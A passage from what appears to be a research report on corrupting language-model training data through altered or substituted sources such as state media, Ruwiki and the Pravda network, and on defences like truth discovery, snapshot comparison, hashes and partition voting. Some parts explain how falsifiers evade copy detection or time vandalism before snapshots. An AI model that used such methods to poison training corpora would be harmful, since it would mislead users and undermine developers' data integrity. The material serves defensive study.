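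*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, lists models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI among the additions. It also describes a panel of six judge models. In the original test, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. The panel reduces the risk that a judge favours answers from its own company's models. But the judges changed along with the models, so a small difference between the old and new scores might not reflect a real change in the models.

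### How closely this resembles corpus substitution

China's media system can affect a model in some of the same ways as a substituted encyclopedia. One authority controls what many outlets print, so their accounts agree and use the same wording. Censorship also leaves less text that contradicts the official account. Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but note that it does not require intent, and they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models.

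They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of text, uses consistent phrasing, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. None of these conditions requires propaganda. A smaller study of national vaccine schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence models in the same way.

China's case did not involve replacing a reference work, however. The official text is scattered over a vast number of websites, and Chinese Wikipedia is still available to developers. The comparison of word vectors from Baidu Baike and Wikipedia is closer to a true substitution, though it used much older technology. State media also repeat a message across hundreds of thousands of articles, while an encyclopedia may state a fact in only a few. The audits are therefore better evidence that slanted text can influence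 a finished chatbot than of how much an altered encyclopedia could influence one.

The scattering also makes the problem harder to correct, because a developer who discovers an altered encyclopedia can go back to an earlier snapshot, but there is no uncensored copy of the Chinese web to use instead.

### State media in small languages

A dataset released in October 2026 allows comparisons between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for training. "State media" includes both outlets under government control and public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The researchers took each outlet's label from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control.

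| Language | All web pages in the collection | Share from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.21 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

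The Uyghur share is so high mainly because the collection has so little Uyghur text. State media supply only about 30,000 Uyghur pages, which would make up 0.004% of the Russian text. A government can therefore supply much of the text in a small language by paying a small newsroom to publish every day, especially if it also prevents independent outlets from operating. It would have to publish thousands of times as much to reach the same share in Russian.

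The Uyghur figure does not show that one government dominates the language. All the Uyghur-language outlets that State Media Monitor labelled were state-controlled, but the other 41.5% of the pages came from unlabelled outlets. Li and colleagues do not divide the Uyghur pages by country, and rival governments may have published some of them. A large state-media share does not prove government control either. In Norwegian Nynorsk, for example, every state-media page came from an independent broadcaster.

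The shares also cover web pages on every subject. State media probably supply a larger share of the text about politics, but the researchers did not calculate a share for news alone. They counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, which helps explain why their figure for Chinese is 0.2%, while Waight and colleagues, who searched for state-coordinated wording on any site, found 1.64%.

If a government controlled the news in a small language and then captured that language's Wikipedia, little text in the language would contradict it. Text in other languages might still help counter its claims, because models can carry some knowledge across languages. But Llama 2's changes were largest in languages that share characters with Chinese, so text in unrelated languages may be of limited help.

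Independent text can disappear even without censorship. In the English collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets began to block the crawlers that collect training data, while controlled outlets mostly did not. These figures use each outlet's 2025 label for every year, so the rise reflects changes in the number of pages, not in how the database classified outlets. Labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so most of the competing text in English comes from elsewhere.

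### Retrieving state media while answering

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model searches state media before it answers. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belonged to. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question appeared in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory.

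In one setting, the system searched only the outlets of the country whose language the question used, so a question in Russian retrieved Russian state media. This imitates a language in which one government supplies most of the text. In the other, the system searched the outlets of every country with a claim. The researchers measured bias with the formula

Δ = (*C* − *N*) / *N*,

where *C* is how often answers in the controlling country's language agree with Wikipedia about who holds the territory, and *N* is the average for the other claimants' languages. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, for example, the bias is 100%.

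When the system searched a single country's English-language articles, which are aimed mainly at foreign readers, the bias exceeded 100% for Command-R and Llama. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. The researchers could not tell whether the English articles were more slanted or English text influenced the models more. Searching the outlets of all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

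State media also reduced the agreement between the models' English answers and Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and search method, and increased it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 combinations. Li and colleagues treat this agreement as a measure of factual accuracy, which favors Wikipedia because a system that retrieves its articles will tend to agree with them. If someone replaced Wikipedia with an altered edition and used the same edition to check the answers, answers that repeated the altered claims would be scored as accurate.

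### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It adds text to the web without removing or replacing any. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in early 2025 that the network might be intended to influence language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

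Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the explanation later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions on subjects reliable outlets had hardly covered. They argue that the chatbots' searches found the network because little else was available, and that this does not show the network had manipulated the models.

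The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for an article promoting them. Neither test shows that the network changed what models learned in training. The network does not remove other accounts, so a reliable outlet can reduce the network's influence on searches about a neglected subject by covering that subject.

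## Detection tests: checking one source against others

A developer who wants to keep an altered encyclopedia out of a model has to find the alterations before training. An altered article is easier to come across when someone has replaced the whole source than when someone has planted a few documents, because even a small sample will probably include one. Recognising the alteration is harder, because the checker needs something to compare the article with, and people often use the encyclopedia itself to check facts.

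### How large a sample must be

If someone has altered a share *f* of the articles, a random sample of *m* articles contains at least one altered article with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If an attacker alters 250 articles in an encyclopedia of 7 million, a sample of 1,000 would include an altered article only about 3.5% of the time. If a replacement edition alters 5% of the articles, a sample of 100 would include one 99.4% of the time. At Ruwiki's rate of just under 1%, a sample of 500 would be enough for a 99% chance of including one.

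These figures assume that the checker recognises every alteration. If the checker recognises each one with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*m*. For the edition with 5% of its articles altered, a sample of 100 gives a 92% chance if the checker recognises half of the alterations, and a 39% chance if they recognise one in ten. If the checker can't recognise any of them, a larger sample doesn't help.

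Correctly guessing which subject was altered helps detection more than checking a larger sample. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine, so three articles chosen at random from that group would include at least one changed article about 99% of the time.

Many checks also rely on poisoned examples differing from the rest of the data, and substitution removes that difference. For example, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, describe defences that assume poisoned examples produce the strongest features inside a model. Altered articles that agree with one another do not stand out in this way. If a new edition moves a border in every article but one, the article with the original border looks wrong.

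### Truth discovery

Researchers who combine databases have long faced a similar problem, because their sources disagree and they don't know beforehand which to trust. Truth discovery methods jointly estimate how reliable the sources are and whether their claims are true. A source gets more weight when it makes claims that seem true, and a claim is rated more probable when sources with more weight support it.

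*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so a majority vote gets his birthplace wrong. There is a majority answer for four of the other five politicians. The source that says Hawaii agrees with all four of those answers, while one of the other sources agrees with three and the other with one. The method therefore gives the first source's vote more weight and chooses Hawaii.

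The same reasoning could favour a selectively altered encyclopedia, because its many accurate articles would earn it a high weight that also applies to the altered ones. One possible remedy is to ignore facts on which every source agrees. The survey notes that these facts reveal little about which source is better, and that removing them improved results in one study. But it also warns that they affect the reliability estimates, so a checker should be careful about removing them.

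#### A worked example

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, give a formula for combining sources that work independently. If a source is right with probability *A* and a question has *n* possible wrong answers, the source multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by

*nA* / (1 − *A*).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely at first. An encyclopedia that is right 99% of the time gives odds of 99 to 1 in favor of its answer. A source that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1, so three independent sources that agree give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three contradict the encyclopedia, its answer still has a 61% probability of being right. A fourth such source that agrees with them raises their combined odds to 256 to 1 and lowers the probability of the encyclopedia's answer to 28%.

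An alteration is easier to catch when there are more possible wrong answers, because independent sources are then less likely to make the same mistake by chance. With ten possible wrong answers, an ordinary source's multiplier rises to 40 and the encyclopedia's to 990, so two ordinary sources, whose multipliers multiply to 1,600, outweigh the encyclopedia. An altered birth date should therefore be easier to catch than an altered answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a government ordered an attack. But the formula assumes that errors are accidental, and sources that share a political slant can easily agree on the same wrong answer.

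Copies of the encyclopedia add no evidence, because they repeat its answer without an independent check. If a checker mistook a single mirror for an independent source with the same accuracy, the odds in favor of the encyclopedia's answer to the two-answer question would rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1. Seven ordinary sources would then be needed to outweigh them, instead of four.

#### Finding the copies

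Dong and colleagues detect copying through shared mistakes. Accurate, independent sources will often give the same true answer but should seldom give the same false one. With the settings the researchers used for a set of bookshop listings, each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. Because the method compares answers rather than wording, it could in principle link an altered encyclopedia to questions, summaries and paraphrases generated from it.

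But the method depends on identifying which answers are false. If it initially treats the encyclopedia's altered claims as true, the mirrors that repeat them seem to share true answers, which is only weak evidence of copying. The researchers warn that a heavily copied source can win the first round of voting and make its copies harder to detect, so they look for copying from the start.

A test of the approach used 877 online bookshops that disagreed about who wrote 1,263 books. The results for 100 of the books were checked against their covers. A simple majority vote was right 71% of the time. Allowing for each shop's accuracy and for copying between shops raised this to 87%, and also treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. Shops that others copied often were not especially reliable. A majority vote among the ten most-copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

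They also simulated deliberate falsification, with 25 ordinary sources and increasing numbers of falsifiers. Even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true answer. Falsifiers did better in a test where their leader was right about everything except the target, and the others copied 80% of its answers and filled in the rest at random. Four of these falsifiers could overturn one true answer, but overturning five answers took more than 700 falsifiers, probably because each additional shared falsehood made the copying more obvious. Like the sampling calculation, this suggests that a large alteration is easier to detect than a small one. That advantage in detection disappeared when the falsifiers filled in half of their answers at random and so looked more independent. In that case, 100 or fewer were enough to overturn 50 true answers.

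#### Truth discovery on the web

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. By default, every source started with an assumed accuracy of 80%. The method estimated how likely each claim was to be true, used those estimates to update each source's accuracy, and repeated both steps until the estimates stopped changing much. This produced trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Much of the work went into separating errors on the page from the far more common errors made by the extraction software. A checker for an altered encyclopedia would face the same problem, because its own misreading of a correct sentence could look like an error in the encyclopedia.

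The Google researchers called detecting copying among billions of sources an open problem, and their basic formula treats sources as independent. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that accounting for copying can slow truth discovery by a factor of 10 to 100. Ignoring copying is also risky, because some methods guess or decide wrongly when sources copy one another, according to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), which compares 12 methods.

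The Google team could also set each site's starting accuracy by checking what share of its facts matched Freebase, a public database. This gives the method a better starting point, but Freebase itself drew on Wikipedia. If someone had replaced Wikipedia before Freebase took facts from it, websites that repeated the altered claims would have started with higher scores. The survey by Li and colleagues also relies on Wikipedia in a small example, where search results give three heights for Mount Everest and the survey treats Wikipedia's figure as the truth. A method evaluated this way can't reveal that Wikipedia is wrong.

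### Contradictions within one encyclopedia

A replacement corpus made in a hurry might contradict itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool built to find such contradictions. It takes one short statement from an article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for relevant passages, and uses a language model to judge whether any contradict the statement. It can look up background on unfamiliar terms and on people who share a name. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for a person to review.

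The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 statements chosen at random from the English Wikipedia snapshot of 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, of which people confirmed 23 as real contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. The other 21 were false alarms. The researchers estimated with 99% confidence that the share of contradictions in the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%. They consider this estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

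Semnani and colleagues also built a harder test from 955 statements that people had labelled, about a third of which contradicted something else in Wikipedia. On the half they reserved for final testing, CLAIRE classified 69.3% correctly. Its AUROC was 75.1%, which means that, given one contradictory and one consistent statement, it would score the contradictory one higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. These results used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, so a repeat today would probably do better.

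Many of the false alarms involved harmless differences, such as rounded numbers, translated titles, facts from different periods, or two people's opposing beliefs. Others came from honest disagreement among scholars, especially about historical events and scientific classifications. History had the highest rate of possible contradictions of any subject, and political editors are most likely to make changes there. A checker would therefore have to look for deliberate alterations to history among an unusually large number of ordinary disagreements.

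Counting contradictions would reveal little about whether someone had replaced the encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia contains between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradictory facts. If a new edition changed ten facts in each of 350,000 articles, or 5% of the encyclopedia, it would contain 3.5 million altered facts. Even if every one of them contradicted another article, the ordinary contradictions would outnumber them by more than 10 to 1.

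CLAIRE compares an encyclopedia only with itself, so it could pass an edition that had been carefully rewritten to be consistently wrong. It is better suited to finding places where an incomplete rewrite left the old account intact. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

### Checking a finished model's answers

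Another approach is to check a model's answers after it has finished training. A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann tested this in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, according to NYU Langone Health. The team added medical misinformation to the Pile, an open collection of training data. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Those million tokens came from 2,000 articles, and the researchers had generated 150,000 articles in 24 hours.

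Tests of general ability are a poor way to look for an altered source. Standard medical benchmarks did not show the damage, and overall accuracy did not show the differences between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia in the word-vector study.

Oermann's team did better by comparing the models' statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster, reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't account for the harmless statements that the check also flagged. The method needs no access to the training data, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model.

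Checking one source against others depends heavily on having a reliable database. Medicine has large databases of this kind, but many historical and political claims do not fit into simple relationships, and no neutral authority keeps an agreed list of them. Even medical databases are not fully independent. Developers build biomedical knowledge graphs from medical literature, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether someone could corrupt these graphs with machine-written text. A general knowledge graph built from an altered encyclopedia would confirm the altered claims.

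If a check flags an answer, the next task is to find the document behind it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine open models on 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, then tried to trace the models' answers back to the right article. The training text also included near-copies of each article with the key facts deleted or changed. A method that looks only for similar wording can easily confuse these with the originals, as it could confuse altered and original versions of an encyclopedia entry. The best method put a correct article among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. Tracing answers to a real encyclopedia would be much harder, because there would be millions of articles to search and the same facts would appear on many other websites.

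### Other language editions

Other language editions of Wikipedia can provide independent evidence. The administrators who controlled Croatian Wikipedia for years did not control the other editions, so comparing its articles on the Second World War with those in related languages might have exposed the differences early. A government that replaced one edition would have to replace dozens of others to make them all agree.

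Semnani and colleagues left comparisons between languages for future work. These comparisons are difficult partly because editions copy from each other. Tatariya and colleagues found that the article on Alexander Fleming in Assamese, an Indian language, was mostly a direct copy of the English one. If five editions have translated the same English article, their agreement counts as one source in the truth discovery formula. Some large editions also contain little to compare. Cebuano, a Philippine language, has more than 6 million Wikipedia articles, but Tatariya and colleagues removed about 80% of them as near-duplicates.

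Language editions that work independently often disagree even when nobody has captured any of them. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that earlier research found that editions cover their own regions more and differ in their accounts of contested history. Editors of one edition may describe a battle as a victory while editors of another describe it as a massacre. A difference between languages is therefore a reason to look more closely at a claim, and a sudden change in one edition is better evidence of tampering than a long-standing difference.

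### Earlier snapshots

Comparing an encyclopedia with an older copy of itself avoids some of these problems, because the checker only needs to know what has changed, not what is true. A mirror made before the replacement is excellent evidence of what the encyclopedia used to contain, though it is not independent evidence that a claim is true.

The study of Ruwiki shows how such a comparison can work on a large scale. Trokhymovych and colleagues found the last version that Ruwiki shared with the original encyclopedia, then listed the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had since added or deleted. They scored the similarity of each deleted sentence to each added one from 0 to 1, based on the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, and treated any pair scoring above 0.6 as a single edited sentence. A reviewer could then see the old and new wording side by side and easily spot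 even a one-word substitution. Matching would be harder for an edition that, unlike Ruwiki, did not share its version history with the original, though a checker could still compare its text with a snapshot of the original.

Snapshots also differ for legitimate reasons. In December 2020, for example, China and Nepal announced a new height for Mount Everest, and a comparison of snapshots from before and after would flag the correction just as it would a falsehood. A checker therefore needs a way to decide which changes matter. A sudden replacement might stand out because many articles on one subject would change together and in the same direction. A slow capture like the one at Croatian Wikipedia would produce much smaller differences between consecutive snapshots. Comparing snapshots several years apart would make the total change visible, but it would also include all the ordinary updates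 from those years.

Statistical tests can be used to check a whole dataset for changes. Esfandiari and colleagues developed one for sources that were once clean but may since have been poisoned. They prove that any poisoning that meets their mathematical definition of success leaves a trace that an efficient algorithm can detect with better than random accuracy. In experiments on two collections of images with hidden triggers, the test's error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of those of the best existing method. An encyclopedia is a different problem because honest editors also change it all the time. A developer could not tell from a statistical difference between two snapshots which claims are false.

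### Omissions and facts with only one source

Removing an article creates no false statement for a checker to find. CLAIRE starts from a statement in the encyclopedia, so it can't test one that is no longer there. Truth discovery has the same weakness. *Knowledge-Based Trust* avoids penalising a source for having few facts, provided they are correct, so deleting every article about a massacre could leave an encyclopedia's high score intact.

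Comparing snapshots can reveal deletions, just as the comparison with Russian Wikipedia revealed the articles missing from Ruwiki. A gap that has always existed is harder to find. A checker can discover that Baidu Baike has no page on the Tiananmen protests only by comparing the site with another encyclopedia. Even then, a page may be missing only because nobody has written it, so the checker has to look for a pattern, such as an encyclopedia that covers most of a country's modern history but none of its protest movements.

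The encyclopedia may be the only source for an obscure fact. Truth discovery then accepts its answer, because no other source counts against the encyclopedia's odds of 99 to 1. A person could check the original birth record or an old newspaper, but this is slow and may be possible only for a small sample. The references in an altered article may not help, since Ruwiki's editors replaced many of those too.

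Other sources also become less useful for checking the altered edition as people generate new text from it, because its claims then seem to have wide support. Restricting the comparison to text from before the replacement would exclude these derived sources, but it would also exclude new evidence, including all reports of events that happened after the replacement.

### Tests on a fully replaced encyclopedia

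Comparison with an original edition appears to be the only one of these methods that researchers have tried on a fully replaced encyclopedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues used it on Ruwiki, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used a looser version, based on similarity of meaning, on Grokipedia. Both teams already knew that a new edition existed and which encyclopedia to compare it with. They measured what had changed and did not test whether a developer without that knowledge would have noticed the replacement.

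Researchers have tested the other methods on different problems. They tested truth discovery on bookshops, web facts and simulated falsifiers, CLAIRE on the ordinary English Wikipedia, and the medical check on a collection in which 0.001% of the tokens were false. A more direct test would give checkers several snapshots, some with thousands of coordinated changes and some with only ordinary edits, without telling them which were which. Researchers could vary how many articles were altered, how carefully the altered articles were made to agree, and how much of the original text survived elsewhere, and count the missed replacements and false alarms.

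## Controls in the data pipeline

Besides checking an encyclopedia's text for alterations, a developer can control how the text gets from the publisher to the training run. These controls work well against an outsider who briefly tampers with an article or file, but much less well against a publisher or developer who decides to change the source.

| Step | Control | What it stops | What it misses |
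|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a snapshot | Random copying order, or a delay for review | Short-lived false edits | Changes that the edition's own moderators support |
| Releasing the file | Hash (file fingerprint) and digital signature | Tampering after release | False text in the original file |
| Storing copies | Public log and independent copies | Different files for different users; later rewriting | Changes made before release |
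| Accepting a new version | Comparison with the old version; approval by a second person | Sudden replacement | Slow capture; a decision by management |
| Processing the text | Signed provenance record | Unrecorded changes by staff | Recorded changes that nobody questions |
| Setting the mixture | Cap on effective weight | Heavy repetition of altered text | Claims that few other sources contradict |
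| Testing | Fixed list of facts | Changes to the listed facts | Changes to other facts |
| Recovering | Old snapshots | Further use of the altered text | What existing models have already learned |

### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Wikipedia's snapshots are predictable, so an outsider can time a false edit so that the snapshot software copies it before a volunteer removes it. One of two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker cannot predict when a particular article will be copied. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to reverse vandalism on English Wikipedia. If copying the whole encyclopedia takes 24 hours, the software has only about a 10% chance of reaching a given article in that time. The researchers estimate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker does not use other accounts to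 restore the false text.

The second remedy is to delay releasing the snapshot and apply the corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers catch about half of the bad edits they have recorded within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave a tenth of those edits in the snapshot. Only corrections from trusted moderators would be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

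A one-day delay would have outlasted the script that damaged Meta-Wiki for 23 minutes in March 2026, but it would not have helped with Croatian Wikipedia, where the trusted moderators were themselves distorting the articles. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could choose rarely edited articles, smaller languages with fewer moderators, or changes too subtle for a reviewer to notice. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it, but their paper does not mention any change to how Wikimedia takes snapshots.

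### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a publisher announces the hash of a snapshot, developers can compute the hash of their own copy and reject it if the two differ. For a collection of many items, the maintainer publishes a hash *H*(*xᵢ*) for each item *xᵢ*, and the download program keeps a new copy *xᵢ*′ only if

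*H*(*xᵢ*′) = *H*(*xᵢ*).

An intruder who replaces a file on the publisher's server might also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature is harder to forge because the publisher creates it from the file with a private key, which it can store on a different machine. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Carlini and colleagues found that only two of the ten image collections they studied came with hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more collections added them: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests they observed, though users have to choose to run it.

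Strict checking can discard a lot of harmless data when a collection consists of web addresses. Of 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons, and a strict check would throw out all 1.8 million changed images. An encyclopedia snapshot avoids this problem because it is a finished file that should never change.

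The main limit of hash checks, for every kind of file, is that a match proves a developer has the file the publisher issued, but not that its contents are true. If Ruwiki signed its edition, every genuine copy would pass the check, including its rewritten articles. A captured edition would pass for the same reason. A developer that swaps one encyclopedia for another in its own files can also compute a new hash for the replacement.

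### Public logs and independent copies

Carlini and colleagues recognise that their main defences depend on honest maintainers, so they suggest public logs like those that record websites' security certificates. A publisher would add the hash of each snapshot to a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. Developers could then confirm that they had all received the same file. This would stop a publisher, or an intruder on its server, from sending an altered encyclopedia to one AI company and the original to everyone else. A publisher could still send the altered version to everyone, but the log would keep a dated record of each release.

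Independent copies make it harder to alter old versions of a corpus unnoticed. Suppose three libraries each download a snapshot on the day of its release and publish its hash. If one library's copy later differs from the other two, a developer can tell which one changed. The copies would also expose an owner who quietly altered old versions, as the operator of Archive.today did with stored web pages. But the libraries must download their copies separately, since two copies taken from the third library would include any changes it had made. They must also download them before the corpus is replaced, or they will only preserve the altered edition.

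### Provenance records and review

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend that developers sign a dataset after downloading it and that each person who revises it sign the new version. They want developers to store the data and its history of changes in databases where people can add entries but not overwrite old ones. They also advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the data.

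Signed approval records are the strongest protection against an employee who secretly changes the training files. They are weaker against someone with authority to approve the change, because the record will contain a valid signature. They do not prevent a replacement that management openly chooses.

Removing a snapshot's markup changes its hash, so the cleaned text can't be checked against the official snapshot's hash. If the cleaning program always produces the same output from the same input, a second employee can run it on the official snapshot and check that the result matches the file prepared for training. A provenance record should also name the snapshot used to generate each set of questions or rewrites, because restoring the encyclopedia doesn't correct them.

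When a new version of the corpus arrives, a developer can keep using the old one until one person has compared the two and a second has approved the switch. Software companies commonly review code changes the same way. Waiting a few months before using a new snapshot would also give the public time to notice a sudden replacement. Olmo 3's developers had this protection, perhaps by accident, because they used a snapshot more than two years old.

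Slow capture of a corpus is harder to stop this way. According to the NSA guidance, gradual changes in a system's accuracy and performance probably reflect natural drift in its input data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. If a group of editors rewrote an encyclopedia over ten years, the effects would look like drift by this standard, so reviewers should also compare the corpus with a much older snapshot.

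### Caps on effective weight

A developer can also limit how much any source contributes. If a source holds *n* tokens and the run is *T* tokens long, capping its effective weight at *c* means that the number of passes *r* must satisfy

*r* ≤ *cT*/*n*.

A 1% cap would have allowed GPT-3 one pass over Wikipedia instead of 3.4. That limit would allow Olmo 3 about 16 passes, far more than its developers would want, so the cap would provide no protection in the largest recent runs.

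A cap on training tokens per article would be more useful, provided it also counted generated text. Counting tokens this way would show how heavily the SYNTH dataset draws on a small number of articles, even though SYNTH is a tiny part of the whole run. However, the cap would also limit varied rewrites of accurate articles, which help models learn facts. Developers already limit repetition, but they don't describe this as a defence against altered sources in any of the documented mixtures.

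Capping the encyclopedia's weight helps little with an obscure event that only the encyclopedia covers, because a lower weight may stop the model from learning a true account as well as a false one.

### Fixed fact tests

NSA and its partners recommend retesting a model each time a developer introduces new data. For an encyclopedia, the developer could keep a fixed list of questions, confirm the answers from independent sources, and compare how models trained before and after a new snapshot answer them.

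The developer should count changed answers by subject as well as in total. Suppose a list has 1,000 questions, 50 on each of 20 subjects, and two models trained on the same data answer 5% of them differently by chance. If one of the subjects is a war and a new snapshot changes another ten answers about it, the total would rise from about 50 to 60, which could easily be chance. But changed answers about the war would rise from two or three to about a dozen, which would be easy to notice.

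Training two large models for such a test would be too expensive, and small models may not learn the relevant facts from either edition. Checking whether the articles themselves still support the listed answers is cheaper, and this check could run on every new snapshot before training.

The list has to remain secret, because an attacker who knows it can leave those facts unchanged. It also needs regular updates for elections, deaths and new research. A few thousand questions can cover only a small part of an encyclopedia with over 7 million articles, so the choice of subjects matters. Territorial disputes, wars and national leaders are sensible places to start, given what Ruwiki's editors changed.

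### Rolling back to an older snapshot

Keeping old snapshots lets a developer stop using an altered edition without correcting it sentence by sentence. Reverting to a snapshot discards legitimate updates made since then, but the developer could limit this loss by restoring only the affected subjects.

The compute needed to correct a model that has learned from the replacement corpus depends partly on when the model saw the altered text. Developers usually mix encyclopedia text throughout the main pretraining run, so removing its influence cleanly may mean repeating the entire run. If the altered text appeared only in a later stage, they can go back to a copy of the model saved before that stage and retrain from there. Olmo 3's midtraining stage was less than 2% as long as its main run, so repeating it would take far less compute.

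### Voting between separately trained models

Another defence limits how many models a replaced source can affect. NIST describes Deep Partition Aggregation, a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced for image classifiers. A developer divides the training data into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each, and uses the models' most common answer. Altering one group can change only one model's answer.

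Suppose nine models each learn from a different source, and six name one country as the owner of an island while three name another. Replacing one source can turn the 6–3 vote into 5–4 at worst, so the answer stays the same. Replacing two can turn it into 4–5 and change the answer, but only if both sources belong to models in the majority and both models switch to the rival answer.

The general rule is that the answer cannot change if the number of affected models is at most

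⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋,

where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer, *n*₂ is the number for its strongest rival, and *t* is 1 if that rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. For a 6–3 vote the result is 1, whichever answer would win a tie.

Levine and Feizi's certificate counts individual training examples an attacker adds or removes. A hash of each example determines its group, and each group trains one model, so one addition or removal affects one model's vote. Editing an example counts as both a removal and an addition because the edited version may land in a different group. If each group is a whole source instead, replacing an entire encyclopedia affects only one vote.

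This guarantee depends on keeping the sources separate. If three other groups contain mirrors, summaries or questions made from the altered encyclopedia, one replacement can affect four votes. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it certifies the wrong answer if six of the nine sources were wrong from the beginning.

#### Why this costs more in pretraining

Dividing the data makes each model weaker. A model trained only on Olmo 3's Wikipedia text would see about 1/1,600 as many tokens as Olmo 3's main run used. It could answer many factual questions but would probably be a poor assistant. A model trained only on program code might be unable to answer anything about the disputed island. The developer could create nine large, varied groups, but every answer would still require running nine models. Voting is also harder with free text than with image labels,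 because someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

The method is more practical for retrieval-augmented generation. One model can answer the same question nine times, using a different library each time, and the system can count the answers. This requires no retraining, and the operator can remove a suspect library immediately. Keeping the libraries separate also prevents one source from determining the answer by repetition, which changed models' preferences in experiments by Schuster and colleagues.

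The guarantee then covers only the libraries. If the model itself learned from an altered encyclopedia, it may favour the altered version in all nine answers. Libraries with nothing on the subject should abstain, but on an obscure question that may leave only one vote, which provides no protection.

### TildeOpen's filters against propaganda

Some developers remove text by website or subject because they distrust its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model with 30 billion parameters and 34 European languages. Tilde wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data, most of which came from large web collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb 2.

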